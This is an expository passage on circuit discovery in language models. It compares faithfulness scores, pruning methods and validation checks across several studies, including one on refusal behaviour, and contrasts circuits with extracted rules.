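- *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) looks at how a model refuses requests. When only the top-ranked connections kept their normal signals, the model refused 52% of the time. With the same number of connections, chosen in two stages, it refused 91% of the time.
- *Query Circuits* (2025) kept 5,000 of the 386,713 connections in a small Llama model, or 1.3%. The circuits had a faithfulness of about 0.6 on multiple-choice exam questions.
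- *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-2 on sentences where the model has to work out which person receives something. The circuits, apparently cut to 5% of the connections, scored between −0.85 and 0.40 even on the kind of sentence used to find them.

In the refusal experiment, ranking connections individually required 21,605 connections, about twice as many as the two-stage method, to reach similar faithfulness. This is probably because the strongest connections don't always form a path from the prompt to the answer, so a weaker connection may be needed to complete one. MofN has a related weakness because it tests groups of links one at a time and can remove two groups that are needed together.

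Which connections a method keeps also depends on how researchers score it. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) found that prioritizing connections that support the right answer brought small circuits closer to a score of 1. Under a second measure in the same benchmark, a higher score is always better, so any opposing connection counts against the circuit. By that measure, removing the link that keeps the burglar alarm silent after the owner enters the code would raise the alarm's score.

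Some common checks are easy to pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit did better than all of its random sets. That shows the selection isn't arbitrary, but a circuit could pass and still miss much of the behaviour. Another check removes the circuit and tests what is left. In *Query Circuits*, the remainder always failed, even for unfaithful circuits, so its failure is weak evidence that a circuit is complete. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how models distinguish living from non-living things, stops at the smallest circuit that reaches 85% average faithfulness. The remaining 15% may be spread evenly or concentrated in a few kinds of sentence.

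### Where the comparison with rules breaks down

Circuits with the same faithfulness score can differ in fidelity, the share of prompts on which they give the same answer as the model. Suppose the model scores the right answer 5 points above the wrong one on every original prompt and scores the two equally on the altered prompts. A circuit that scores the right answer 3 points higher on every original prompt has a faithfulness of 0.6 and always agrees with the model. A circuit that scores the right answer 10 points higher on half the original prompts and 4 points lower on the other half also has a faithfulness of 0.6, but it agrees with the model only half the time. Researchers could report fidelity alongside faithfulness.

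A rule omits an input by not mentioning it, but an omitted connection in a circuit test still carries a replacement signal, such as the one from the altered prompt or an average over many prompts. The choice of replacement can change the score. Unlike a fixed weight, a connection's strength also depends on the task and prompts that researchers use to measure it.

For a single unit with on-or-off inputs, there is only one shortest exact set of conjunctive rules, so a link that appears in no rule is unnecessary. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) considers models in which two circuits with few connections in common both perform a task almost as well as the full model. In such models, connections left out of one circuit as weak may be central to the other, and an auditor can't treat either circuit as the only explanation.

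The largest difference is that a circuit has no if-part. It identifies the components that take part in a task, but a person can't tell from it which prompts will lead to a refusal. To count errors of omission and commission, someone must first add a statement of when the model will refuse, such as "if the request mentions a weapon", and compare it with the model's answers on new prompts.
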